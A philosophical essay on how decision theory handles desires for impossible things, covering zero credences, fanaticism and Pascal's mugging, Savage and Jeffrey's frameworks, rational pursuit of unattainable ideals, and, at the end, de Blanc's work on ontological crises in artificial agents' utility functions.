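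The example supports the claim that possibility is independent of preference. Bob's utilities represent how good various worlds would be, and his credences represent how likely he is to be in each of them. He can rank worlds that could never exist without distorting his choices, because he gives them credence 0 and they therefore add nothing to the expected utility of any option. He gains nothing by removing them from the ranking beforehand. Similarly, a diner who likes trout best, then cake, then soup doesn't have to revise her tastes when the waiter tells her there is no trout.

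The meaning of the figure of 1,000 is less obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that an option has utility only relative to other options, and that we can measure this by asking which lotteries a person would accept. If the ride is worth 1,000, Bob is indifferent between having cake for certain and a lottery that gives him a 1 in 998 chance of the ride and otherwise soup. But nobody could run this lottery, so Bob's utility for the ride depends on what he would choose in a situation that he believes cannot arise.

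### Very small chances of enormous prizes

Now suppose that Bob is less sure. He thinks he has no chance of a ride if he does nothing, but a 1 in 10,000 chance if he takes a physics course, because he might then work out how to build the machine. Taking the course makes him worse off by 1, the difference in value between cake and soup.

(He cannot begin with a credence of exactly 0 that he will ever have the ride. On the usual rule, his credence in the ride after learning something is his earlier credence in both together, divided by his earlier credence in what he learned. If he started at 0, the answer is always 0. So 1 in 10,000 is his credence in the ride *given* that he takes the course, and he has it before he opens a book.)

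If the ride is worth 1,000, the course has an expected gain of 0.1, which does not cover the cost. If the ride is worth 1,000,000, the expected gain is 100 and Bob should enrol. He breaks even when the ride is worth 10,000. With a credence of one in ten million, he would break even at ten million.

Many people are uneasy about this, because the same calculation can justify almost anything. In Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a fantastic reward the next day. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can promise a reward big enough to make up for it. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that any sure good, however great, is worse than a tiny chance of some sufficiently enormous good.

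Fanaticism is surprisingly hard to avoid. Swapping a certain good outcome for a 99.9% chance of something ten times better looks like an improvement. So does a second swap that again multiplies the chance by 0.999 and the prize by ten. After about 9,200 swaps the chance is down to 1 in 10,000, and every step looked worth taking. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that any theory must imply at least one of three things: the final gamble is worth taking; at some point a tiny increase in risk is not worth taking, however much larger the prize; or A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), thinks that the first option, fanaticism, is the least bad. Jeffrey Sanford Russell is not persuaded, and in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2024)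 he shows that general principles behind two of the recent arguments for fanaticism are inconsistent with fanaticism itself.

One could ignore very small chances. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon proposed treating any probability below about 1 in 10,000 as zero, reasoning that a healthy man of 56 does not worry about dying in the next day. But small chances add up. Someone who ignored a daily risk of death just below this threshold for ten years would have roughly a 30% chance of dying from it. Buffon's defenders can reply that we should assess the ten years as a whole, but they then need to explain which choices should be assessed together.

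Another response is to put a ceiling on utility. If nothing could be worth as much as 10,000 units of utility to Bob, a 1 in 10,000 chance of anything would never justify giving up 1 unit. But someone already close to the ceiling would turn down enormous improvements to avoid a slight risk.

The standard axioms of decision theory only partly settle this. Leonard Savage, whose theory is described below, assumed that if you prefer one option to another, adding a small enough chance of any given prize to the worse option will not change your preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with an axiom of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, on which a small enough chance of a terrible outcome should not deter you from a modest gain. Many people deny that they would risk their lives for $10, yet they would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill. These assumptions rule out a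 ride of infinite value, since any chance of that would outweigh the cake. But a fanatic can accept that for each prize there is a chance small enough not to matter, and still hold that any chance, however small, would matter if the prize were large enough.

None of this affects someone whose credence is exactly 0. Everyone in the dispute can agree that he should have the cake. But when the prize is large, the difference between a credence of 0 and a credence of one in ten million can matter a great deal.

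### When only the impossible thing matters

In the café example, Bob also values things he can get. Suppose instead that he cares only about the ride, so that cake, soup and everything else are worth 0 to him. Every option open to him then has an expected utility of 0, so decision theory permits him to order soup, leave or stay until closing time, but gives him no guidance in choosing.

His preferences are still coherent. He ranks the ride above everything else and is indifferent between the rest, which breaks no rule. His trouble comes from how little else he cares about. If he had even the faintest preference for dry socks over wet ones, worth 0.001, that would decide every choice in which his socks were at stake. Almost everyone has thousands of such preferences, so the complete tie is mostly of theoretical interest. (Whether it would give Bob a reason to acquire new values is a separate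 question.)

A natural reply is that an agent can ignore the possibility that nothing it does matters, and in some cases this is right. Suppose Bob is 99% sure that time travel is impossible, still cares only about the ride, and is choosing between free courses in relativity and pottery. If time travel is impossible, both courses are worth 0. If it is possible, relativity gives him a 1 in 100 chance of the ride and pottery gives him none. The expected utility of the relativity course is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 0.1, against 0 for pottery. He should choose relativity, just as he would if he assumed that time travel is possible.

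The reply doesn't help Bob if he is certain that nothing he does matters, because ignoring the worlds where that is true leaves him with none to consider. It also fails when his choice affects how likely such worlds are. Suppose a drawer contains the only workable plans for a time machine, and Bob is deciding whether to burn them. If he burns them, nothing he does afterwards will matter to him. That is a reason not to burn them, but he would miss it if he ignored every world in which his later choices make no difference. He can ignore a world only if his present options are equally good in it and his choice doesn't affect how likely it is.

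Jacob Ross makes a similar argument about nihilism, the view that nothing is better or worse than anything else, in *Rejecting Ethical Deflationism* (2006). Someone may suspect nihilism is true while giving some credence to a moral theory on which keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Nihilism gives her no reason to break the promise, and the other theory gives her a reason to keep it, so Ross thinks she can decide what to do as though nihilism were false. He doesn't claim that this makes nihilism less likely to be true.

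Ross's argument is harder to defend than the reply about Bob. Bob's options are equal if time travel is impossible, since he assigns 0 to each. But a nihilist may hold that options have no value at all, rather than equal value. William MacAskill argues in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013) that the principle Ross relies on leads to circular preferences. He also points out that if options cannot be compared on one of the theories a person takes seriously, it is hard to see how they could have a definite expected value overall. Values of zero don't cause this problem, because adding zero leaves a sum unchanged.

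### Savage's outcomes and Jeffrey's propositions

The same difference between zero and undefined separates two versions of expected utility theory, and it determines whether Bob's ranking can include the ride.

Savage's version, from *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), distinguishes outcomes, which are what a person cares about, from states of the world, which she cannot control and may be uncertain of. An act assigns an outcome to each state. For example, going for a walk without an umbrella leads to a miserable walk if it rains and a very comfortable one if it doesn't. If f is an act and f(s) is its outcome in state s, the expected utility of f is

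U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) × P(s),

where u is utility, P is credence and the sum runs over all the states. Utility belongs to the outcome itself, so the ride can be worth 1,000 whatever Bob thinks of its chances.

To derive these utilities from preferences, however, Savage has to assume that a person has preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states. That includes acts with the same outcome in every state, such as getting the ride whether or not time travel is possible, even though getting it when time travel is impossible makes no sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example, an act that leads to drinking lemonade in hot weather if the weather is cold, and doubts that a rational person should have preferences about such things. James Dreier has argued that the problem is less serious than it looks.

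A theorist can also use fewer of these acts. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (2018) replaces Savage's assumption that there is a constant act for every outcome with one that there are at least two that are not equally good, provided that we assign utilities only to finite gambles. Constant cake and constant soup might be enough. But we would then have to learn the value of the ride from gambles in which it is one of the prizes. Savage calls an event "null" if a person is certain that it will not happen, and he takes her to be indifferent between any two acts given a null event. If every available gamble gave Bob the ride only in a null event, his choices between them could not show how much he wanted it. So we seem to need at least one nonsensical act.

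Richard Jeffrey's version, from *The Logic of Decision* (1965), avoids these acts. He treats beliefs and desires as attitudes to the same things, namely propositions, such as the proposition that it will rain or that Bob will eat out tonight. The desirability of a proposition P is an average over the different ways in which it could be true:

Des(P) = Σ Des(Pᵢ) × C(Pᵢ | P).

Here P₁, P₂ and so on are the ways P could be true, and C(Pᵢ | P) is the person's credence in Pᵢ given P. Bob thinks that if he eats out, there is a 60% chance he will have cake and a 40% chance he will have soup, so the desirability of eating out is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2, or 2.6.

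Suppose Bob could ride a stegosaurus, worth 1,200 to him, or a diplodocus, worth 800. To average these values, he needs his credence that he is riding a stegosaurus given that he is riding a dinosaur. Such a conditional credence, C(A | B), is usually defined as C(A and B) divided by C(B), and here both are 0. The desirability of the ride is therefore undefined rather than 0. Jeffrey's ranking includes only propositions that the person gives a credence above 0.

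The claim that we can rank more worlds than can exist is therefore true in Savage's theory and false in Jeffrey's. The difference is greatest for the Bob who cares only about the ride. In Savage's theory he would choose the ride in every state over cake in every state, whereas in Jeffrey's he is indifferent between all the propositions he ranks. That indifference also makes his beliefs harder to detect, because both theories aim to derive a person's credences from her preferences. Savage does this by asking which event she would stake a prize on. Bob would rather stake the ride on rain than on snow, which shows that he thinks rain is more likely. In Jeffrey's theory he may still think so, but he has no prize to stake. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek have raised this worry about defining belief in terms of preference generally, since someone indifferent to everything could surely still think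 one event likelier than another.

Jeffrey's omission seems to be a gap in the formula rather than a discovery about desire. Suppose Bob's credence in the ride is one in ten million, divided equally between the two dinosaurs. The desirability of the ride is then the average of 1,200 and 800, which is 1,000. It remains 1,000 if his credence falls to one in a trillion, or to any lower number above 0, as long as it is still equally divided. At exactly 0 the formula gives the ride no desirability at all, but it would be very strange if Bob's desire also disappeared at that point.

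### Certain agony

Wrenn finds a version of his puzzle here. *A Puzzle about Desire* measures how strongly someone desires P by subtracting the desirability of not-P from the desirability of P, because the desirability of P alone would let someone count as wanting P while being indifferent between P and not-P. If Bob gives the ride some tiny credence and will have cake without it, he wants the ride to degree 1,000 − 3, or 997. But someone who is certain of P gives not-P a credence of 0, so the subtraction cannot be done, and there is no degree to which he wants not-P.

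Wrenn gives the example of someone in agonising pain, who may rightly be certain of it and still want not to be in pain. According to the formula, he can want this only if he is less than certain that he is in pain. The problem arises in both main versions of the theory. Evidential decision theory ranks an act by how good it would be to learn that it was done, and causal decision theory ranks an act by how good its effects would be.

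Wrenn reports that decision theorists usually ignore this problem, because the desirability of something with a credence of 0 never matters to a decision. David Lewis added in *Causal decision theory* (1981) that it is "rash" to give a credence of 0 or 1 to anything that could have been either true or false. Wrenn calls this reply far too cavalier. It may be good advice about time travel, and if Bob took it, his desire would have a definite strength again. But the sufferer's certainty does not seem rash. Even if he should keep a one-in-a-billion doubt, it is hard to believe that his desire for the pain to stop depends on it. The usual reason for ignoring the problem seems right for choice but not for desire, because people want many things they cannot choose.

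Wrenn repairs this by changing the conditional credences, so that they measure how likely A would be if B were true, rather than how likely A is if B is in fact true. He takes the mathematics from Stalnaker's *Probability and Conditionals* (1970). In Stalnaker's example, he knows that Kennedy was assassinated, but may still think that Kennedy would very probably have won the 1964 election otherwise. Stalnaker represents this with a function that takes conditional credences as basic and defines an ordinary credence as a credence conditional on a logical truth. The function agrees with the old ratio when B has a credence above 0, but it can still have a value when B has a credence of 0. That value represents what the person would believe if he knew B.

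With these credences the sufferer can suppose that he is not in pain, consider what his afternoon would be like, and prefer it. Bob can suppose that he is riding a dinosaur, with an equal chance of each kind, and he again wants the ride to degree 997. The repair keeps every answer the ordinary theory gives and adds answers where that theory gave none.

Wrenn's change to the mathematics also has support that does not depend on wishes. Hájek (2003) argues that the ratio is a doubtful analysis of conditional probability, not its definition, and that conditional probability should be the basic notion. If a point is chosen at random on a perfectly spherical globe, the chance that it falls exactly on the equator is 0. But if it does fall there, the chance that it is in the western hemisphere is surely one half, and the ratio cannot give that answer.

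But the repaired theory places few limits on what Bob should imagine. When he gives a supposition a credence of 0, Stalnaker requires only that the imagined state of knowledge be coherent and include the supposition. Bob may suppose that the stegosaurus is placid and the afternoon glorious, or that he falls off and something eats him. His desire has a definite strength either way, but that strength depends on which story he finds more likely, and he can never check the story against evidence from actual dinosaur rides.

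### Contradictions

The repair works for the sufferer, and for Bob if a world with time travel is coherent, but not for the student who wants pi to be a rational number. No coherent state of knowledge includes that supposition. For such cases Stalnaker stipulates, partly for formal convenience, that everything has a probability of 1, because everything is "known" in what he calls the absurd state of knowledge.

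Wrenn's formula gives a meaningless number for the student's desire that pi be rational. Suppose that the only outcomes are cake, soup and the ride, that the student values them as Bob does, and that she is going to have cake. If pi were rational, each outcome would have a probability of 1, so the desirability of pi's being rational is 3 + 2 + 1,000, or 1,005. Subtracting 3 for the cake she is going to have gives 1,002 as the degree to which she wants pi to be rational. She wants two and two to make five to the same degree, because every contradiction gets the same total.

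The total also depends on how we describe the outcomes. If we divide cake into cake eaten with a fork and cake eaten with a spoon, each worth 3, the total rises to 1,008. This would make no difference for ordinary propositions, because the credences would be divided too. The choice of zero matters as well. We can subtract 1,000 from all of a person's utilities without changing any of her ordinary preferences. Cake is then worth −997, soup −998 and the ride 0, which add up to −1,995. Subtracting −997 from that total leaves −998, so the student now wants pi *not* to be rational, though nothing about her has changed.

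It would be better to leave the desirability of a contradiction undefined, but then the student faces the same problem the sufferer did before the repair. Another approach is to add impossible worlds, in which pi is rational but not everything else is true. This has some appeal, because mathematicians do reason selectively from contradictions. In the standard proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, they suppose that it is a fraction in its lowest terms and show that the numerator would have to be even, but they don't go on to infer arbitrary claims about the numerator. But there is no agreed way of assigning credences to impossible worlds, and Stalnaker's argument that rational credences must be coherent depends on the possible outcomes being logically consistent.

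The standard theory has trouble with mathematically impossible tasks even before anyone discovers that they are impossible. Stalnaker assumes an idealised knower who implicitly knows everything that follows from what he knows. Such a person would never have wondered whether he could square the circle with a ruler and compass, so the theory cannot describe the geometers who did.

### What might have been

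Richard Bradley and H. Orri Stefánsson use counterfactuals differently in *Counterfactual Desirability* (2017), extending Jeffrey's theory so that the value of an actual outcome can depend on what would have happened otherwise. One of their main examples is a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. People choose between A and B, and separately between C and D, and a ticket numbered from 1 to 100 decides the prize.

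| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| B | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| C | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| D | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer B to A, and C to D. Expected utility theory cannot accommodate both preferences if the prizes are just sums of money. Within each pair, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble one takes, so they should make no difference, and without them the two choices are identical. But people can explain their preferences by pointing out that someone who took A and drew ticket 1 would have nothing when she could have had $2,400 for certain, which is worse than just having nothing. Bradley and Stefánsson's theory lets people count missing out on the certain $2,400 as part of the outcome, and they show that someone with both preferences can then be maximising desirability.

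Wrenn holds that we use counterfactuals to evaluate something that did not happen, while Bradley and Stefánsson hold that they also affect the value of what did happen. On Bradley and Stefánsson's theory, the woman who turned down the job in Lisbon need not be mistaken if she finds her present job worse than she would have without the offer. Bob could in principle feel the same about his cake, though Kahane's constraint of realism would count against him.

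## Goals that can be approached but never reached

Bob can rank the dinosaur ride above everything else without doing anything about it. If he made the ride his goal, he would spend his evenings in the garage building a time machine that he knows cannot work. Aristotle thought that anyone who claimed to choose the impossible would seem a fool, and in the late twentieth century Larry Laudan and Robert Nozick each turned this into a rule about which goals a rational person can have. The rule seems right about time machines, but it is harder to accept when the goal is a perfectly just society or the whole truth about some subject, which nobody will ever reach but people can get closer to.

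### The rule against unattainable goals

In *Science and Values* (1984), the philosopher of science Laudan wrote that it is "surely a mark of unreasonableness and irrationality" to adopt a goal when we cannot think of anything we could do to promote it. Separately, he says the same of goals whose attainment we could not recognise. Cíntora (1999), in *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims*, sets the first claim beside another passage, where Laudan calls a goal demonstrably utopian if it "cannot possibly be achieved, given our understanding of logic or the laws of nature". Building a perpetual motion machine would be such a goal, as would being in two places at once, an example of Laudan's that appears in Freedman (2006), *Normative Naturalism and Epistemic Relativism*.

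Laudan needed a rule of this kind because he treats scientific method as advice about means. For example, "avoid ad hoc hypotheses" is short for "if you want to develop very risky theories, avoid ad hoc hypotheses". Such advice is only as good as the goal it serves, and someone with a bad enough goal could use it to justify any method at all. Laudan therefore wanted grounds for rejecting some goals, and unattainability was the main one. His argument seems to be this:

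1. The point of having a goal is to guide action, by helping us to choose the best means to it.
2. No action furthers an unattainable goal.
3. So an unattainable goal cannot help us to choose means, and it is irrational to adopt one.

Cíntora (2008), in *¿Pueden los ideales ser racionales?* ("Can ideals be rational?"), quotes two conditions for rationality from Nozick's *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). A rational person "does not have desires that she knows are impossible to fulfil", and she has no goal to which she knows "there is no feasible route, however long", from where she is now.

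Bob fails the condition on desires even if he never enters the garage. But Laudan's argument supports only the condition on goals, because a desire, in the broad sense of favouring some outcome, need not guide action. If by "desire" Nozick instead means something that enters into a person's decisions, his two conditions are nearly the same, and Bob may satisfy both.

Laudan also had trouble saying where the rule gets its authority, since he wanted to base his theory of science on evidence about how science works. Harvey Siegel objected that even if evidence shows a goal to be unattainable, it cannot show that nobody should pursue it. Freedman replies on Laudan's behalf that scientists criticise each other's aims as unrealisable, so anyone who studies scientific practice will find the rule there. She adds that the rule might then change as the practice changes. This defence also gives no reason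 to apply the rule outside science, so Laudan needs the argument about guiding action.

### Getting closer

The weak point in that argument is the claim that no action furthers an unattainable goal. Nobody can cool anything to absolute zero, but physicists have cooled gases to within a billionth of a degree of it. Someone who wants to reach absolute zero therefore has reason to prefer a refrigerator that gets closer to it. Armando Cíntora (2006), in *Are Impossible Goals Rational?*, argues that an impossible goal can be rational if it is valuable and people can approach it without any known limit. He calls such goals ideals.

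Cíntora thinks that Laudan confuses promoting a goal with achieving it. In one of the passages quoted above, goals are irrational if no action would promote them, and in the other if nobody can achieve them. The goal of social justice is irrational only by the second test. Cíntora argues that means need only lead towards an end to be rational, and he compares giving up a valuable goal because one cannot fully achieve it to a tantrum. He concedes that it may be irrational to adopt a goal that one can neither reach nor approach, but thinks such goals are rare. *On pursuing the unattainable* (Agassi, 1981) takes a similar middle position, that attempting the impossible is sometimes rational but not every impossible aim is reasonable. *Epistemic Values in Science* also accepts Laudan's objection to demonstrably utopian goals but applies it very narrowly.

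If a goal can be approached only up to a known limit, people can aim at the limit instead. A heat engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases it at 300 can turn at most half of that heat into work (1 − 300/600). Engineers who know this can still improve the engine, but they have no reason to aim at perfect efficiency. Nobody knows of a similar limit on justice or self-knowledge.

A critic might still say that the idealist should aim at something attainable, such as a fairly just society. Cíntora answers that any specific substitute would lose much of the ideal's appeal, and that we don't know in advance how close is close enough. This is a good objection to settling for a fixed level of justice, but not to aiming for as much justice as we can get. Someone who ranks the societies within reach and works for the best of them will do just what the idealist does. She may rank perfect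 justice above them all, but it makes no more difference to her choices than the dinosaur ride made to Bob's order in the café. So Cíntora is right that the idealist can be rational, but it is less clear that she needs the ideal.

Getting closer to a goal is also not always valuable. With a ruler and compass, one can construct a square as close in area to a given circle as one likes. But the geometers who tried to square the circle wanted an exact construction, so even a very good approximation was worth nothing to them. Bob similarly turns down every simulation of the ride, however closely it resembles the real one. Cíntora's defence works only when being near the goal provides part of its value.

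Cíntora's other arguments vary in strength. He notes that people admire those who struggle for impossible ideals, such as St Francis, who aspired to a perfect Christian life, and he thinks Laudan's rule would favour a resigned slave over Spartacus. But people may admire courage or devotion without thinking it rational. In his earlier paper, Cíntora describes a 1950s Soviet dissident who struggled for political freedom while knowing it was practically impossible. The Soviet Union ended in 1991, so the dissident's cause was unlikely to succeed in his own time rather than impossible. Cíntora also observes that reaching a goal often brings disappointment, whereas a goal that always lies ahead can keep a person going for a lifetime. This benefit of having the goal may be large, but it does not depend on whether the goal is any good.

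### Aiming high for the sake of the effects

In *Ethical Idealism* (1987), Nicholas Rescher argues that it can be rational to pursue what he calls lost causes, even when one knows they are unattainable. Rescher gives two reasons, according to McConnell's *Review of Ethical Idealism, by Nicholas Rescher* (1989). First, pursuing an impossible goal sometimes serves an attainable one, as when a commander tries to win a hopeless battle to impress his superiors. Second, people sometimes achieve more by attempting too much. An actor may try to make everyone in the audience angry, and a police chief may try to abolish corruption in his force. Neither expects to succeed completely, but each does better than he would with a more modest aim.

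McConnell doubts that these people are really pursuing the impossible goal. If the commander thinks the battle is hopeless, he may only hope to look as if he is trying to win. One might also say that the actor's real goal is to move as many people as he can. Rescher replies that the actor can move 90 per cent of his audience only if he aims to move 100 per cent.

The reply is plausible for the actor, who would be delighted if everyone were angry and can get closer to that with each person he angers. It is less plausible for the commander, whose fighting brings him no nearer to victory. McConnell finds it hard to see how someone can believe that a goal is unattainable and still see himself as pursuing it. Cíntora's distinction removes much of this difficulty, since the police chief can see himself as pursuing honesty every time he dismisses an officer for taking bribes.

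Rescher also claims that there is no operative difference between pursuing a goal with a minuscule chance of success and pursuing one with none. McConnell thinks the difference is important, and decision theory supports him, since a big enough prize can justify acting on a minuscule chance but not on a zero chance.

Rescher judges an ideal by the benefit of pursuing it, and *The Uneasy Union of Ideality and Pragmatism in Inquiry* (Rescher 2008) again defends unrealistic ideals by their practical results. In Parfit's terms, this defence gives state-given reasons, because they come from the effects of having the goal. Such reasons can justify the police chief's campaign without showing that a completely honest force would be good, though presumably it would. They also depend on the effects being good, so this defence would fail if the campaign made officers hide their bribes more carefully.

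### Symbolic utility

Nozick's own theory of value offers another defence of impossible goals. In standard decision theory, an action gets its value from the outcomes it may bring about. Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, argues that an action can also get value from what it symbolises, even if it does nothing to cause that thing. A man may compulsively wash his hands, for example, because washing symbolises being free of guilt. One sign of such value is that people persist in an action despite strong evidence that it does not have its supposed effect.

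Symbolic utility does not behave like expected utility. A one-in-ten chance of reaching a goal need not have a tenth of the goal's symbolic value, and it may not symbolise the goal at all. In *The Nature of Rationality*, Nozick therefore gives it a separate term in his formula for the value of a decision:

DV(A) = w₁ × CEU(A) + w₂ × EEU(A) + w₃ × SU(A).

Here CEU and EEU are the expected utilities of action A in causal and evidential decision theory, SU is its symbolic utility, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights the person gives them. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to join a march for perfect justice. She thinks it will change nothing and take up her afternoon, so both expected utilities are −2. But marching stands for being on the side of justice, which gives it a symbolic utility of 9. If each weight is one third, the value of marching is (−2 − 2 + 9)/3, or about 1.7. If staying at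 home is worth 0, she should march.

Cíntora uses this theory against Nozick's condition on goals. He argues that, for some people, struggling for an ideal symbolises being the kind of person they want to be and gives them the lasting self-respect they need for a good life. So the pursuit of an ideal can be rational under Nozick's theory even though his condition forbids it.

Nozick says that symbolic utility may let us achieve, in a sense, "what is causally or conceptually impossible". In a note, he credits Bernard Williams with observing that some symbolic meanings involve fantasies that are strictly impossible, and that it is unclear how to assign utilities to them. Nozick is unwilling to rule out that even an incoherent situation could have high utility for us. If so, the student who wants pi to be rational might gain some utility from an action that symbolises pi being rational, though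 decision theory has no satisfactory way to measure how much.

In another note, Nozick draws a distinction that he might use to answer Cíntora. A person can have a goal and act symbolically to achieve it, or can have the symbolic connection itself as the goal and act to bring that about. If the woman's goal is to stand up for justice, she achieves it by turning up, and she satisfies Nozick's condition. This probably describes many people on marches, but not all, and for some the symbolism may depend on having the larger goal. A woman who cared only about being the sort of person who seeks perfect justice, and not about justice itself, would not be that sort of person. In her case there is a real tension between Nozick's theory of value and his condition.

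The argument proves more than Cíntora wants, because it doesn't require the goal to be approachable. He concedes that it may be irrational to pursue goals one cannot even approach, but symbolic utility could justify pursuing them too. Bob might build a time machine out of cardboard because building it symbolises the ride, and if that means enough to him, Nozick's formula could favour it. Nozick does advise caution when a symbolic action has terrible consequences. He thinks a rational person would look for a different action with nearly the same meaning but without the harm. A cardboard time machine, for example, is safer than one with a reactor.

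### When coming closer makes things worse

Cíntora's main defence of ideals assumes that getting closer to one is an improvement, but sometimes it isn't. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one of the conditions for an efficient economy cannot be met, it is not in general best to meet the others. Suppose a monopolist pollutes a river. A monopolist usually produces less than competing firms would, and so pollutes less. If the government cannot control the pollution, breaking up the monopoly brings the economy one condition closer to the ideal but may leave people worse off.

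The same thing can happen with any ideal whose parts depend on each other. Suppose a sailor's ideal boat has a tall mast, a large sail and a heavy keel, and is worth 10 to her. A boat with only the tall mast is slow but safe, and is worth 4. A boat with the tall mast and the large sail but no keel is likely to capsize in a strong wind, and is worth 1.

| Conditions met | Value |
|---|---|
| Tall mast | 4 |
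| Tall mast and large sail | 1 |
| Tall mast, large sail and heavy keel | 10 |

If she cannot get a keel, she should stop at the mast. But if she measures her progress by how many conditions she has met, she will fit the sail and lose 3.

This matters more when the ideal is unattainable. A sailor who expects a keel next month may reasonably fit the sail now, since going from 4 to 1 is a step towards 10. If she will never have a keel, she can justify the loss only if she is working towards some other boat that is better than the one she has, though short of the ideal.

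"Approaching" an ideal can therefore mean either becoming more like it or getting more of what makes it worth having. Cíntora needs the second meaning, because under the first his defence would imply that the sailor should fit the sail. But to know whether a change gets her more of what matters, she has to compare the boats within her reach, and she can't do that just by knowing which boat would be perfect.

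Resemblance to the ideal is still a good guide when adding a missing part never makes things worse. If the mast, sail and keel were worth 3, 3 and 4 whatever else the boat had, adding any of them would always improve it. The police chief's ideal may be like this, if each officer who stops taking bribes makes the town a little better off however many others carry on. When the value of each part depends on the others, the ideal can still help someone who knows why each part belongs to it. A sailor who cannot have a keel, but understands that it keeps the boat upright, will choose a smaller sail, which makes her boat better even though it is less like the ideal.

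Rescher recognises a related danger. McConnell reports Rescher's example of a "perfectly safe" car with a top speed of 1.75 miles an hour, which achieves one good feature at the complete expense of another. Rescher concludes that we should let our ideals limit one another. That seems right, but it means someone with several ideals will sometimes have reason to move away from one of them.

### Trying as a way of finding out

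Immanuel Kant suggests a different use for impossible desires in a footnote to the introduction of the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). He had defined the faculty of desire as the power to make things real through one's ideas of them, and critics objected that people also have wishes they know they cannot fulfil. Kant replies that even then we strain towards the object, although we know the effort is useless. His examples include wanting to undo the past and wanting to skip the wait for a longed-for moment. He grants that such longings can exhaust people, and asks why nature made us prone to them. He answers that if we used our powers only when we were sure they were sufficient, we would leave most of them unused, because we usually learn what we can do only by trying.

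Nozick similarly suggests that it may be useful, especially for the young, to overestimate a possible project's chances of success, since otherwise nobody would try anything new and daring.

Suppose a woman is considering ten projects and would have to give up 1 unit of value to try each. Nine are hopeless and one would bring her 20 units, but she can't tell which. If she tries all ten, she gives up 10 units and gains 20, so she comes out 10 ahead, whereas she would gain nothing by waiting until she was sure of success. Her readiness to try is therefore worth having, even though nine of her attempts will fail.

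This argument defends a general tendency, and it depends on her not knowing which projects are hopeless. If a friend tells her which nine will fail, she should drop them and save 9. The geometers who tried to square the circle before Lindemann's proof didn't know whether it could be done either, and trying was a sensible way to find out. Someone who understands the proof and still looks for an exact construction can't defend the attempt this way.

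Kant treats wanting to undo the past as a by-product of a tendency that is useful to people who are mistaken or unsure about what they can do. He does not claim that the desire itself is useful. His account explains why someone might go on wanting what she knows to be hopeless, but it gives her no reason to want it. Bob's desire was useful in the way Kant describes while he was studying physics, because it led him to find out whether he could build the machine. Once he had his answer, it no longer had that use.

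## Desires whose object turns out to make no sense

In the original version of Bob's story, he wants to ride a dinosaur himself. Physics leads him to believe that his later stages are the people who develop out of him as he is now, and that they all live after him. So nobody riding a dinosaur in the Cretaceous could be one of them, not even a man with Bob's face and memories. This is worse for Bob than learning that nobody will ever build a time machine.

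Bob could question this before giving anything up, since it depends on a definition of "later stage" that he need not accept. In 1976 the philosopher David Lewis distinguished external time from a traveller's personal time, which is roughly the time his own watch shows. A traveller who steps out among the dinosaurs an hour after lunch, by his watch, is at a later stage of his life but at an earlier date. If "later stage" is defined by personal time, Bob's desire makes sense, although it is still impossible to satisfy.

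Some desires have a more serious problem, because they assume something that does not exist. Suppose that twins, one on Earth and one on Mars, want to blow out their birthday candles at the same moment in an absolute sense, regardless of who is measuring. According to special relativity, there is no absolute simultaneity. Observers in relative motion can disagree about which distant events happen together, and none of them is wrong. Better clocks therefore would not help the twins.

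### Three answers

Participants in the 2013 discussion of Bob disagreed about what he should conclude. Some said that he never had the desire he thought he had. They argued that nobody can pursue a goal that makes no sense, so when Bob studied physics he was doing something else and misdescribing it as pursuing time travel. That seems right about someone who claims to want to taste a prime number and cannot say what would count as tasting one. But Bob can say a good deal about what he wants, and his desire kept him studying for years and makes him refuse every simulation. If it wasn't a desire to ride a dinosaur in the past, we need some other account of what it was. His goal is also contradictory rather than meaningless, since we understand the description "a person in the past who is one of Bob's later stages" well enough to see that nobody could fit it.

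Others said that Bob still has the desire, and that it merely ranks worlds that do not exist. A reader of *Which values are stable under ontology*, an online essay about which values survive a change in one's picture of the world, took the same view. The reader imagined a boy who walks home looking forward to the cake his mother promised, and finds that she was too busy to bake it. The boy's values have not changed, and the reader thought the same of a believer who discovers that there is no God. Another reader objected that a believer, unlike the boy with his cake, thinks other things are good because of God, so the discovery disturbs the rest of his ranking too. This is a real difficulty for the view, because people rank worlds under descriptions, and a discovery can show that the terms of those descriptions refer to nothing, as well as that the top-ranked world does not exist.

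The remaining answer is to value the nearest thing that does exist instead. One participant said that in Bob's place he would redefine "later self" to ignore jumps in time, as long as the person stayed the same. If physicists then found that there was no past at all, he would settle for a world with lower entropy. The first step seems sensible, but Bob probably wouldn't recognise the result of the second as what he had wanted. Anyone who gives this answer needs a way to tell good replacements from bad ones.

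### Carrying a utility function to a new model

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) treats translating a utility function from one model of the world to another as a mathematical problem. He considers an agent whose utility function assigns values to the states of a particular model, or "ontology". If the agent adopts a better model with different states, the function doesn't apply to any of them. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. In one of his examples, an agent's goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all.

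His solution is a mapping, φ, that translates each new state into an old one, or into several old ones with different probabilities. The utility of a new state s is then the average utility of its translations:

U₁(s) = Σ U₀(t) × φ(t | s).

Here U₀ is the old utility function, t runs over the old states, and φ(t | s) is the probability that s translates as t.

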